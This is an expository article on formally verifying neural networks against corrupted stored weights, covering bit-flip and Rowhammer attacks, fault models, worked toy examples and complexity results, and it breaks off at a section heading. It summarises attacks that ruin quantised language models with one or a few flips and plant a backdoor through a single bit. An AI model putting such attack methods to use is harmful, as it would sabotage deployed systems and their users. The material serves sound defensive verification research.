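# Formal verification of neural networks against corrupted weights

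## How stored weights become corrupted, and what a verifier proves

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a given set, including untested ones. Most work in the field considers changes to the input and treats the network itself as fixed. But a deployed network's weights are numbers stored in a computer's memory, and they can change if an attacker flips a few bits or the hardware fails. Verification against corrupted weights aims either to prove that the network still answers correctly after any permitted change to at most k weights, or to find a change that makes it answer wrongly.

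### The network and its parameters

The simplest networks to verify are feedforward networks with ReLU activations. Such a network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b thus turns its input x into ReLU(Wx + b), except that the last layer omits the ReLU. A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

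*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network as its worked example. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and all its biases are zero. The first hidden neuron has weights −0.7 and −0.3, and the second has 0.3 and 0.7. On the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron's weighted sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the second neuron gives 1. The first output has weights −1 and 0, so it equals 0. The second has weights 0.857 and −0.143, so it equals −0.143. The first output is larger, so the network classifies the input as class 1.

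### How memory holds a parameter

Training usually produces parameters as floating-point numbers. Engineers often convert them afterwards to integers, typically of 4 or 8 bits, to save memory and time. This conversion, called quantisation, is common in devices. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving chip, which stores all network weights as 8-bit integers.

The conversion needs a step size. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues use, the step size of a layer is its largest parameter, sign ignored, divided by the largest positive integer that the format can hold, which is 7 for 4 bits and 127 for 8 bits. Each parameter becomes the nearest whole number of steps. In the output layer of the small network the largest weight has size 1, so the step is 1/7. The weight −0.143 is therefore the integer −1. (Before quantisation it was −0.2. Four bits are coarse.)

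Memory holds the integer in two's complement, the usual binary code for signed integers. In this code the top bit counts negatively and all the others count positively. For Q bits v_Q, …, v₁ and step size Δ, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, write the value as

Δ × (−2^(Q−1)·v_Q + 2^(Q−2)·v_(Q−1) + … + 2·v₂ + v₁).

With four bits, −1 is 1111, because −8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1. Flipping one bit gives 0111, 1011, 1101 or 1110, which are 7, −5, −3 and −2. The change to 7 matters most, because it raises the weight from −0.143 to 1. The second output on the input (1, 1) then also rises from −0.143 to 1, which changes the network's classification to "class 2".

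The size of the jump depends only on the bit's position. Flipping bit j changes the integer by 2^j, counting the lowest bit as bit 0. *SANAI* (2026), which describes a defence for quantised networks, notes that flipping the sign bit moves the weight by half of its whole range. In 8 bits, a sign flip turns 85 into −43, a change of 128. But no flip can take the integer outside the range −128 to 127, so a corrupted weight is never much larger than the layer's largest original weight.

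Floating-point storage has no such limit. A 32-bit float consists of a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, and its value is the mantissa times a power of two. The number 0.078125, for example, is 1.25 × 2⁻⁴. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it by less than a hundred-millionth. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent and gives 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, or about 2.7 × 10³⁷. Any neuron that uses this weight produces an enormous value, which dominates all other values in the layers after it.

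Real quantised networks mix the two formats, or mix integers of different lengths. Many image networks with 8-bit weights keep their biases as 32-bit integers, and quantised language models often keep some small groups of parameters as floats (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*). The worked example above stores its biases in the same 4 bits as its weights. A 32-bit bias can change by much more than a 4-bit or 8-bit one, so a proof about a network like the example does not carry over to a mixed network.

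### What causes a fault

A fault is a change to the stored value of a parameter, whether an attacker or chance caused it. The best-known deliberate cause is Rowhammer. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. When a program accesses one row very often, charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows, and some of their bits flip. The program can cause this without writing to those rows or having permission to, which worries operators of cloud machines that several customers share.

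For years, Rowhammer was demonstrated only on the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of NVIDIA graphics processors, the chips that run most large networks, and used them to cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. Error correction had been enough to stop the four earlier attacks on graphics memory, but by September 2026 *GPUThor* (2026) had extended such attacks to memory protected by it.

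An attacker with physical access to a chip, or control over its power supply, can corrupt weights in other ways. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) lists undervolting and laser beams alongside Rowhammer, and *BARE-AI* (2026) adds clock signal disturbances and electromagnetic pulses. According to *BARE-AI*, the errors can occur singly, in clusters within one memory word, or in bursts across neighbouring addresses. A burst that changes more than one parameter counts here as more than one fault.

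The same errors can also occur by chance. A particle of radiation that strikes a memory cell can deposit enough charge to flip its bit. Analog chips store each weight as a physical quantity, such as a conductance, that drifts as the device ages. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, name hardware deterioration and background noise as sources of parameter corruption in networks built as physical devices. Drift changes very many weights slightly, whereas a bit flip changes one weight, possibly by a lot.

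The cause of the corruption is irrelevant to verification. *SANAI* models memory as a channel that flips each bit with a fixed probability, regardless of the cause. A proof does not depend on that probability either, because it covers every change that its assumptions allow, however unlikely.

### How much damage a few flips do

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) showed in *Terminal Brain Damage* that flipping a single bit can destroy over 90% of an image classifier's accuracy. Before then, the common view was that networks tolerate errors in their parameters well. Engineers routinely delete a large share of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, and in one experiment, an image classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy when 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters were randomly corrupted. Hong, Frigo and colleagues looked for the worst single flip instead of the average one, in 19 image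 classifiers with 32-bit floating-point parameters. In the smaller models they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured accuracy after each flip; in the larger ones they tested samples. All 19 had a parameter in which one flip destroyed over 90% of the accuracy. In roughly half of all parameters, a flip could remove more than a tenth of the network's accuracy.

Corrupting a weight's exponent can make its value very large, and these large values did the harm. Measures that kept values small reduced it. In a classifier of handwritten digits, quantisation cut the share of vulnerable parameters from about 50% to 1 or 2%. Quantisation therefore looked like a partial defence, and researchers focused later attacks on quantised networks to test how much protection it gave.

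Bai and colleagues aimed to make an image classifier misclassify one chosen picture while behaving normally on all others. Later attacks targeted language models, which have a different architecture from the ReLU networks above but store their parameters in the same formats. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) looked for the fewest flips that would ruin a language model. *SilentStriker* (2025) added the condition that the damaged model should still write natural-sounding text. Abumandour and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows none of the parameter values. The table gives some of their results, all for networks with 8-bit weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question.

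| Network | Flips | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 7.37 on average | the chosen picture gets the attacker's label; accuracy on other pictures falls by 0.09% | Bai and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | MMLU from 69% to 0% | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | MMLU from 79% to 8% | Guo and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5 | MMLU from 64% to 4% | Guo and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | 50 | accuracy below 10% on several benchmarks | *SilentStriker* |
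| ResNet50 (images), on a real machine | about 10 on average | median accuracy from 96.1% to 21.6% | Abumandour and colleagues |

Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so a score of zero suggests that the damaged model no longer produces answers in a usable form. Guo and colleagues measured each score on only 100 questions and reported the best of three runs, so the exact percentages are rough, but a fall from 69% to zero is too large for that to matter. One flip was enough in 11 of their 14 tests on 8-bit weights. Abumandour and colleagues attacked ten quantised models, six for images or sound and four for language. Accuracy fell to chance in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run needed no more than 24 flips on any model.

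The ResNet-18 result, though the least dramatic in the table, is perhaps the most important for verification. An operator who monitors overall accuracy would not notice a loss of 0.09%. A requirement on average accuracy does not guarantee correct behavior on any particular input, whereas verifiers prove requirements that cover every input in a region.

Bit flips in random places usually do little damage. When Abumandour and colleagues spread 64 flips evenly over all the parameter bits, median accuracy barely changed on five of the six smaller networks. Sun and colleagues changed 100 parameters of a ResNet-34 image classifier by up to 1 each. Changes chosen at random had no noticeable effect, but the worst case that they found reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 0.1%. Yan and colleagues estimated that less than 0.01% of bits are vulnerable.

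Even rare bit flips can be harmful. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model in 8-bit form, and flipped a different random selection of about three in every ten thousand weight bits each time. The model stayed close to normal in most trials but failed badly in 26. In some of those 26, one flip alone was enough to reproduce the failure.

These figures show why testing gives weak assurance. If one bit in ten thousand is dangerous, a tester who tries 1,000 random flips has about a 90% chance of missing every dangerous bit. Exhaustive testing is slow even for single flips. Hong and colleagues estimated that testing VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, completely would take about 942 days on their computing cluster and would still cover only the pictures in the test set.

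### What an ordinary verifier proves

Ordinary verification keeps the parameters fixed and varies the input. The user supplies a network, an output property and a region of inputs for which the property must hold. Often the region contains every input that differs from a given example by at most a small amount ε in each coordinate, such as all images in which no pixel has changed by more than 1%. For a classifier, the usual property is that the output of the correct class is higher than every other output. The verifier has to prove the property for every input in the region, and there are generally far too many to test one by one.

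A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. A sound but incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" when its method is too weak to settle the case, even though the property may well be true. Testing can show that a property is false by finding an input that violates it, but passing a test proves nothing about the other inputs.

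The small network from above shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. If both inputs range from 0.8 to 1.2, the first hidden neuron's sum lies between −1.2 and −0.8, so after the ReLU it is always 0. The second hidden neuron lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The first output is therefore exactly 0, and the second, which is −1/7 times the second hidden neuron, lies between −0.171 and −0.114. The first output is larger everywhere in the region, so the answer is always "class 1". In this method, called bound propagation, the verifier computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each neuron, layer by layer, through to the outputs.

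In this example, the value entering each neuron's ReLU was either always negative or always positive. Over a wider region, some of these values can take either sign, and plain intervals lose information. Suppose each input ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. Write z for the sum 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ in the second hidden neuron, and h for its value after the ReLU. Then z lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and h between 0 and 1.5. Suppose this neuron feeds two outputs, A = h and B = 0.8h − 0.2. The difference A − B equals 0.2h + 0.2, so A always exceeds B by at least 0.2. A verifier that keeps only intervals cannot prove this. It bounds A between 0 and 1.5 and B between −0.2 and 1, so its lower bound on the difference is −1, which comes from the impossible case in which A is 0 while B is 1.

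DeepPoly, a widely used form of bound propagation, keeps a record of where each value came from. For every neuron it stores, beside the interval, two linear expressions that enclose the neuron's value. The ReLU has a bend at zero, so no single straight line can describe it over an interval that contains zero, but two lines can enclose it. For this neuron they are

z ≤ h ≤ 0.75z + 0.375.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from h = 0 at z = −0.5 to h = 1.5 at z = 1.5. For the lower line, DeepPoly uses either h ≥ z or h ≥ 0, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, which here is h ≥ z. To bound A − B, the verifier first simplifies the difference to 0.2h + 0.2, then replaces h with its lower line to get a lower bound of 0.2z + 0.2. Since z is never below −0.5, the difference is at least 0.1, and the property holds. If h had a negative coefficient, the verifier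 would use the upper line instead. In a deeper network, it repeats the replacement backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain.

The result is sound because the true value of h always lies between the two lines. It is not exact, since the method found a margin of 0.1 and the real margin is 0.2. Each neuron that can be on either side of zero adds some slack. In a large network, this slack can build up until the lower bound falls below zero even though the property is true, and the verifier then returns "unknown".

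A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, removes the slack. It minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The ReLU fits this form exactly if we add a variable a that is either 0 or 1. For the neuron above, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 1.5a and h ≤ z + 0.5(1 − a). When a is 1 they force h = z, and when a is 0 they force h = 0. General-purpose software then minimises A − B over the entire input region. If the minimum is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise, the input that gives the minimum violates the property. In the example the minimum is 0.2, the true margin.

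The exact method can take a long time. Every neuron whose sign could go either way needs its own 0-or-1 variable, so n such neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each, but the worst-case time remains exponential. Bound propagation helps by showing that many neurons never change sign in the region, and it also supplies the bounds, here −0.5 and 1.5, that the constraints need. Verifiers often run bound propagation first and use the exact method only on the cases it leaves unresolved. BFAVerifier, Zhang and colleagues' tool for bit flips, does the same.

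Both methods, as described so far, treat the weights and biases as known constants, so one run covers a whole region of inputs but only one set of stored values. Checking for faults with an ordinary verifier would take a separate run for each corrupted version of the network. The small network has 12 parameters of 4 bits each, so single-bit flips alone would require 48 runs. For an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, they would require about 90 million.

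## Stating the property: which parameters may change, how many, and to what

A verifier for corrupted weights replaces those millions of separate runs with one claim about all the corrupted networks together. As in ordinary verification, the claim needs an output property and an input region. It also needs a fault model, which says which parameters may change, how many may change at once, and to what values. Write θ for the list of stored parameters, X for the input region, and F_k for the set of all lists that the fault model can produce from θ by changing at most k entries. The network is k-fault tolerant if

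for every θ′ in F_k and every x in X, the network with parameters θ′ gives an output on x that has the required property.

A breaking fault is a change from θ to some θ′ in F_k for which the output lacks the property for at least one x in X. A network is k-fault tolerant exactly when it has no breaking fault. One such θ′ and x are enough to show that a network is not tolerant, and anyone can check them by loading the parameters and running the network once. A proof of tolerance has to cover every θ′ in F_k together with every x in X.

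Because F_k allows at most k changes, it includes the unchanged parameters θ, and tolerance for one value of k implies tolerance for every smaller value. At k = 0, the definition reduces to ordinary verification. A network that misclassifies some input in X with unchanged parameters is therefore not tolerant for any k.

Zhang and colleagues define the same property for bit flips and call it BFA-tolerance, after "bit-flip attack". It requires that, under every permitted attack, any input that meets a given condition produces an output that meets another. This form also covers requirements such as fairness. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) calls the certifier's question WSAFE (whether every permitted fault and input lead to a safe output) and the attacker's question WFAULT (whether some fault and input lead to an unsafe one).

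A breaking fault only has to spoil one input, whereas attacks that ruin a model's accuracy need a single fault that spoils many. Different inputs may have different breaking faults, so a network could have a breaking fault for every picture in its test set even though no single fault lowers its accuracy noticeably. Tolerance excludes both kinds of damage, but only for inputs in X.

This last restriction matters for backdoors. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until the input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in a quantised image classifier by flipping one bit. The attack succeeded 98.9% of the time on average and did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean images. If X contains only slight variations of clean images, the classifier may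 still meet the requirement everywhere in X after the flip, so a proof of 1-fault tolerance could be correct without ruling out the backdoor.

Tolerance also differs from a low failure rate. Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, trained a network to compute one step of the AES encryption cipher. With the secret key fixed, this step has only 256 possible inputs, so they could test every possible value of every parameter, one parameter at a time, on every input. Out of 264,011,776 cases, 6,978 gave a wrong output. Training with extra constraints on the parameters cut the failure rate to about one in eight million. Neither network is 1-fault tolerant, because a single failure violates the definition and an attacker would look for one. For errors that occur by chance, the failure rate is arguably more useful.

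### Stored parameters and connections

A fault model can count corrupted connections between neurons or corrupted stored weights. The two counts are the same in a fully connected layer, where each connection has its own stored weight, but they differ in a convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across an image and multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath at each position. A 3 × 3 grid fits into a 28 × 28 image at 676 positions, so each of its nine weights is used in 676 multiplications. Each weight is stored in memory only once, so a bit flip in it changes all 676 multiplications.

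Wurm's definition therefore separates a network's connections from its list θ of stored parameters. A map π assigns to each connection e the parameter it uses, so the connection has weight θ_π(e). A fault changes an entry of θ, which changes the weight of every connection that uses that entry. Wurm calls the largest number of connections that use the same parameter the sharing degree. It is 1 in a fully connected network and 676 in the example above.

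A smaller case shows how counting connections can go wrong. Suppose a convolution with two weights, both 0.5, slides over four pixels that all equal 1. It gives 1 at each of its three positions. The next neuron adds these results to get 3, and the requirement is that the sum stays above 1. If a memory fault changes the first weight to −0.3, all three positions give 0.2 and the sum falls to 0.6, which violates the requirement. If the same change affected only one connection, the sum would be 2.2 and the requirement would hold. A verifier that allowed only one faulty connection could therefore report "proved" for a network that a single memory fault breaks. Allowing three faulty connections would cover this fault, but also many combinations that no single memory fault can cause.

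In accelerators built from memristors, components that store a value as their electrical resistance, a fixed device can hold each weight of the grid. *STAR* (2026) points out that one device permanently stuck at a wrong value then spoils every computation that uses it. But if a machine keeps two copies of a weight for two processors, a flip in one copy leaves the other intact, so the fault model should list them as two stored values.

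A list of weights and biases may also be incomplete. A quantised network must also store its step sizes, which it uses to turn integers back into real numbers. In *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) aimed bit flips at these step sizes, also called scale factors, in vision transformers, a type of image network. In the small 4-bit network of the previous section, the step size of the output layer is 1/7. If memory holds it as a floating-point number, flipping its sign bit changes the outputs from 0 and −0.143 to 0 and 0.143, so the answer changes to class 2. A proof about the network's 12 weights and biases does not cover this fault.

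### Bit flips as a finite list

The most literal fault model for digital memory specifies which bits may flip. Zhang and colleagues let an attacker change up to m parameters and flip up to n bits in each. They represent a particular attack as a set of pairs, each consisting of a parameter and the positions of its flipped bits, and call this set an (m, n)-attack vector. Their m corresponds to k in k-fault tolerance. If n equals the number of bits in a parameter, a faulty parameter can take any value that the format can hold. Alam and colleagues used this model with m = 1.

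In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, m = n = 2 and the attack targets the first hidden neuron of the small network. It flips two bits of the weight −7, changing 1001 to 0011, which is 3, and one bit of the weight −3, changing 1101 to 1001, which is −7. On the input (1, 1), the neuron's sum rises from −10 steps to −4. The ReLU turns both sums into 0, so the attack does not change the output for this input.

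Zhang and colleagues set m = 1 by default because common Rowhammer tools typically achieve only one flip, and flipping several chosen bits is slow and rarely succeeds. They include biases, although most published attacks change only weights. Clustered errors like those *BARE-AI* describes are harder to express with these limits. A 64-bit memory word holds eight 8-bit weights, so three neighbouring flips may all fall in one weight, which needs m = 1 and n = 3, or spread over two weights, which needs m = 2.

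For m = n = 1, the small network has few enough attack vectors to check by hand. Each weight and bias is a stored integer multiplied by 0.1 in the hidden layer and by 1/7 in the output layer. Let X be the single input (1, 1), for which the outputs are 0 and −1/7, and let the required property be that the network assigns X to class 1. Ties go to the lower-numbered class, which is also Wurm's rule. The table lists all 48 single flips.

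| Parameter | Stored integer | Value after flipping the bit worth 1, 2, 4 or −8 | Values that break the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1, weight from input 1 | −7 | −8, −5, −3, 1 | none |
| Hidden neuron 1, weight from input 2 | −3 | −4, −1, −7, 5 | none |
| Hidden neuron 1, bias | 0 | 1, 2, 4, −8 | none |
| Hidden neuron 2, weight from input 1 | 3 | 2, 1, 7, −5 | none |
| Hidden neuron 2, weight from input 2 | 7 | 6, 5, 3, −1 | none |
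| Hidden neuron 2, bias | 0 | 1, 2, 4, −8 | none |
| Output 1, weight from hidden neuron 1 | −7 | −8, −5, −3, 1 | none |
| Output 1, weight from hidden neuron 2 | 0 | 1, 2, 4, −8 | −8 |
| Output 1, bias | 0 | 1, 2, 4, −8 | −8 |
| Output 2, weight from hidden neuron 1 | 6 | 7, 4, 2, −2 | none |
| Output 2, weight from hidden neuron 2 | −1 | −2, −3, −5, 7 | 7 |
| Output 2, bias | 0 | 1, 2, 4, −8 | 2 and 4 |

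Any one of five flips, two in output weights and three in output biases, is enough to break the result, so the network is not 1-fault tolerant even for this one input.

The first hidden neuron has a sum of −10 steps, and no flip raises it by more than 8. The neuron stays at 0, so neither its 12 flips nor the 8 flips in the two output weights that multiply it have any effect. The second hidden neuron has a sum of 10 steps. The worst flips lower this to 2, which makes the neuron's value 0.2 and the second output −0.029. The second output is still below 0, so the second neuron's 12 flips change an output without changing the class.

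The remaining 16 flips act directly on the outputs. Alam and colleagues showed that a fault in an output bias is harmless if it changes the bias by less than the margin between the correct output and its rival. A fault in an output weight is harmless if the change, multiplied by the value of the hidden neuron feeding that weight, is less than the margin. Here that value is 1 and the margin is one step of 1/7, so a breaking flip has to lower the first output or raise the second by more than one step. The first output's weight and bias are both 0, and only flipping their sign bits can lower them. The second output's weight is −1, or 1111 in binary, and only clearing its sign bit can raise it. The second output's bias is 0000, and setting any of its three lower bits raises it, but setting the lowest only produces a tie, with both outputs at 0.

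In Alam and colleagues' own network, faults in the output biases never caused an error. By their condition, the correct output's lead on every input was therefore larger than any change a bias fault could make.

The tie shows why a specification needs a rule for equal outputs. Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026) count a tie as unsafe in *ModelStar*, and under their rule the small network has six breaking flips.

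The count also depends on the input region. In the previous section, bound propagation proved that the intact network always assigns class 1 when both coordinates are between 0.8 and 1.2. The flip that caused the tie at (1, 1) is a breaking fault in this region even if ties go to class 1. With that flip, the second hidden neuron is 0.8 at (0.8, 0.8), so the second output is (1 − 0.8)/7, or about 0.029, which exceeds the first output of 0. That makes six breaking flips under Wurm's rule. If ties are unsafe there are eight, because two of the sign flips in the second hidden neuron can push it to 0 for some inputs, which makes both outputs 0.

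### Boxes

A box gives each parameter an interval of possible values instead of a list. In Wurm's version, each parameter p has a nominal value θ_p and a budget δ_p, and may take any value from θ_p − δ_p to θ_p + δ_p. A parameter with a budget of zero cannot change. Wurm keeps the biases fixed, but this does not limit the definition, because a bias can be written as a weight on a connection from a neuron whose value is always 1.

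A box can replace a list of bit flips if it contains the result of every flip. For the last weight of the small network, the smallest interval containing the results of all four single flips runs from −5 to 7. A proof for this interval also covers the flips. But the interval includes values, such as 3, that no single flip can produce, so a violation inside it may not correspond to a real fault.

A box does not by itself limit how many parameters change. If all 12 parameters had intervals wide enough for their flips, a proof would have to cover 12 faults at once. To express 1-fault tolerance with intervals, a verifier needs 12 separate boxes, each with one parameter free and the others fixed. BFAVerifier's bound propagation handles one parameter at a time in this way.

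Some causes shift several parameters together, and independent intervals would then allow combinations that cannot occur. Zubair and colleagues handle this with what they call perturbation maps. Each map M_j belongs to one unknown number ε_j with its own lower and upper bound, and the corrupted weight matrix is

W′ = W + ε₁M₁ + ε₂M₂ + …

The entries of M_j determine which parameters move with ε_j and by how much. In their example, ε₂ moves one weight by ε₂, a neighbouring weight by ε₂/2, and also a bias. If every map has a single nonzero entry and no two maps move the same parameter, the perturbation model is an ordinary box.

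### A norm bound on a whole layer

The simplest interval model uses one number for a whole layer. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, allow every weight in a layer to change by at most ε:

|Ŵ_ij − W_ij| ≤ ε for all i and j,

where Ŵ is the corrupted matrix. Each layer can have its own ε. Mathematicians call the largest absolute entry of Ŵ − W its ℓ∞ norm, so this is a bound on a norm. It is a box in which all intervals of a layer have the same width. The bound in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, published in 2020, is slightly more flexible and lets each neuron have its own ε.

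Rounding is a natural example. If a layer's weights are rounded to b bits, with levels evenly spaced from the smallest weight to the largest, each weight moves by at most half the gap between levels. That is about 0.4% of the range for 7 bits and 0.05% for 10 bits. Rounding can change every weight, so k is effectively the number of weights in the layer.

Suppose all four output weights in the small network may change by up to ε at once, and the input is (1, 1). The worst case lowers the first output by ε and raises the second by ε, which leaves a margin of 1/7 − 2ε, so the answer is safe as long as ε is below 1/14. Tsai and colleagues' formula for the last layer gives the same limit, because the margin shrinks by at most 2ε times the sum of the hidden values, which is 1 here. But 1/14 is only half a step, and the smallest bit flip in this layer moves a weight by a full step, so the guarantee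 doesn't cover any bit flips in the layer.

### Few large changes and many small ones

The same thing happens in larger networks. Suppose an output adds up n hidden values h₁, …, h_n, each multiplied by a weight. If every weight can move by ε, the output can move by as much as

ε × (|h₁| + … + |h_n|).

If only k weights can move, but each by a larger amount δ, the limit is δ times the sum of the k largest |h_i|. This limit depends only on those k values, unlike the first limit, which grows with the number of active neurons.

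A guarantee against a single bit flip does not imply a guarantee against rounding errors in all the weights, or vice versa. Suppose an output has 8-bit weights with a step size of 0.01, and every hidden value is 1. Flipping the sign bit of one weight moves the output by 128 steps, or 1.28, while rounding moves it by at most 0.005 per weight. With 1,000 weights, rounding errors can add up to 5, so if the correct output exceeds the next highest by 4, rounding can change the answer but a single flip in these weights cannot. With 100 weights and a lead of 1, rounding errors add up to at most 0.5 and cannot change the answer, but one sign flip can.

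A norm bound could cover sign flips only if ε were about half of the range the format can represent. Every weight in the layer could then move that far at once, and hardly any useful network would pass verification. VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*, the documentation of a tool that implements ModelStar, gives analog device variation, bit-flip attacks and quantisation as reasons to verify weights. Intervals can represent all of these, but a proof with intervals of less than 1% of the range does not cover sign-bit flips.

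The right fault model depends on what the memory holds when the verifier runs. If the verifier works on the stored integers of a quantised network, the weights have already been rounded, so a list of possible bit flips is enough. On an analog chip, every weight may be slightly off, so the fault model needs a small interval around each one. If a few devices can also be stuck at wrong values, it must also allow wide intervals for any k of the weights.

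## Why corrupted weights pose a different problem from changed inputs

Ordinary verifiers rely on the weights being known numbers. In the small network, the second hidden neuron adds −h/7 to the second output, where h is the neuron's value. This expression is linear in h, which varies with the input. If the weight w can also change, the neuron adds w × h, a product of two unknowns that linear constraints cannot represent directly.

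Unknown weights multiply together from layer to layer. In a chain of d neurons, each of which multiplies the previous value by its own unknown weight, the output is the input times w₁w₂…w_d. If the weights were known, the output would be the input times a constant, however long the chain.

The difficulty disappears in one common case, when the input region X is a single input and all the faults are in one layer. The values entering that layer are then known, so each corrupted weight multiplies a constant. On the input (1, 1), for instance, the hidden neurons of the small network are 0 and 1, so the second output is its second weight plus its bias. A verifier can then treat the corrupted weights as the inputs of a shorter network that starts at the faulty layer. With a larger input region, or with faults in two layers at once, a corrupted weight and the value it multiplies can both vary.

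### NP, co-NP and the existential theory of the reals

How much harder the product makes verification depends on the fault model. Complexity theory helps compare the cases by sorting yes-or-no questions according to how fast the worst-case work of answering them grows with their size. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding it takes far longer. In co-NP, every "no" has such a certificate.

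For a ReLU network with known weights, deciding whether some input in X violates the property is in NP. A certificate lists the neurons whose ReLU passes its value on; the others output zero. Once the list is fixed, every neuron is a linear function of the input, so a linear program (a MILP without the whole-number variables) can determine in polynomial time whether a violating input fits the list. Deciding whether the property holds everywhere in X is in co-NP, because the same list certifies a "no".

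A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and every question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. ("Complete" means something different in "complete verifier".) Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete, and deciding whether it has none is co-NP-complete. Most researchers believe that P, NP and co-NP are three different classes. If so, no algorithm answers an NP-complete question quickly in every case, and some true properties of networks have no short proof.

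The typical problem in the complexity class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class contains all of NP, since an equation such as a(a − 1) = 0 forces a to be 0 or 1, and it is probably larger. Algorithms can decide any such system, but they are practical only when there are few variables. The complementary class, ∀ℝ, covers deciding whether a system has no solution.

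When a network's output is a polynomial in its weights, an unsafe fault can be hard to write down exactly. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two identity neurons, which output their weighted sum unchanged. Both connections use the same stored weight w, which may lie anywhere between 1 and 2, so the output is w². If an output of exactly 2 is unsafe, the only fault that causes it is w = √2. No finite string of digits gives this number exactly, so nobody could confirm the fault by loading the weight and running the network. Ordinary verification avoids this problem because a linear program with fractions as data, if it has a solution, always has one in fractions of moderate length. A single square root still has a short, exact description, "the positive solution of w² = 2", but when equations of this kind link thousands of weights, the solution may have no short description.

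### Wurm's theorem on shared weights

Wurm proved in September 2026 (Theorem 6.4) that finding a breaking fault in a box is ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks made only of identity neurons. When the weights are known, such a network computes a linear function, and the usual verification questions about it are in P. The added difficulty therefore does not come from the ReLU.

The problem stays this hard even if the input is a single point and each stored weight is read at most twice. The intervals can also be very narrow, with each weight in a network of P stored weights limited to a change of 1/P, 1/P² or any other fixed negative power of P. With 1,000 weights, 1/P² is a millionth. Building memory devices with tighter tolerances therefore does not move the problem into an easier class.

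The proof translates systems of equations into networks. It starts from an earlier theorem by Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth, who showed that a restricted kind of system is already ∃ℝ-complete. Every variable in it lies in a given short interval between ½ and 2, and every equation has the form a + b = c or a × b = 1. One such system is

a + a = b and a × b = 1,

which has the solution a = 1/√2, b = √2. The corresponding network takes the constant 1 as its input and has these parts:

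- **Variables.** Each variable becomes a stored weight with the same interval. It multiplies the input 1, so the neuron behind it has the variable's value. Call the two neurons v_a and v_b.
- **Sums.** The equation a + a = b becomes a condition on the outputs, v_a + v_a = v_b.
- **Products.** The equation a × b = 1 needs an extra stored weight q, which the computation reads twice. One connection multiplies the input by q and gives an output o = q. The other multiplies v_a by q and gives an output m = q × v_a. The conditions are o = v_b and m = 1. The condition on o forces q to equal b, and the condition on m then becomes a × b = 1.

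An output is unsafe if it meets all these conditions, so the network has a breaking fault exactly when the system has a solution. This equivalence requires q to be a shared weight, because if q were two separate weights, the output o would carry no information about the one that multiplies v_a.

Wurm also showed that proving a ReLU network tolerates corrupted weights is ∀ℝ-complete. The proof encodes a system of conditions in a network whose final neuron adds up the absolute amounts by which the conditions fail. The property requires this total to be above zero, so the network is tolerant exactly when the system has no solution. Training a ReLU network is ∃ℝ-complete, and Wurm attributes both results to multiplying an unknown weight by an activation.

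The theorem concerns the hardest networks of each size, which are unusual. In the construction for tolerance, h can never be negative, so a breaking fault has to bring it to exactly zero. The difficulty beyond NP comes from requiring exact answers about real-valued weights. If a verifier may instead overlook violations smaller than some margin, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then any fault that violates the property by more than the margin still violates it after we round the weights and the input to enough binary digits. For a bounded input region, the number of digits needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The rounded values are then a short certificate, so this relaxed search is in NP even with shared weights.

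### Bit flips: guess the fault and check it

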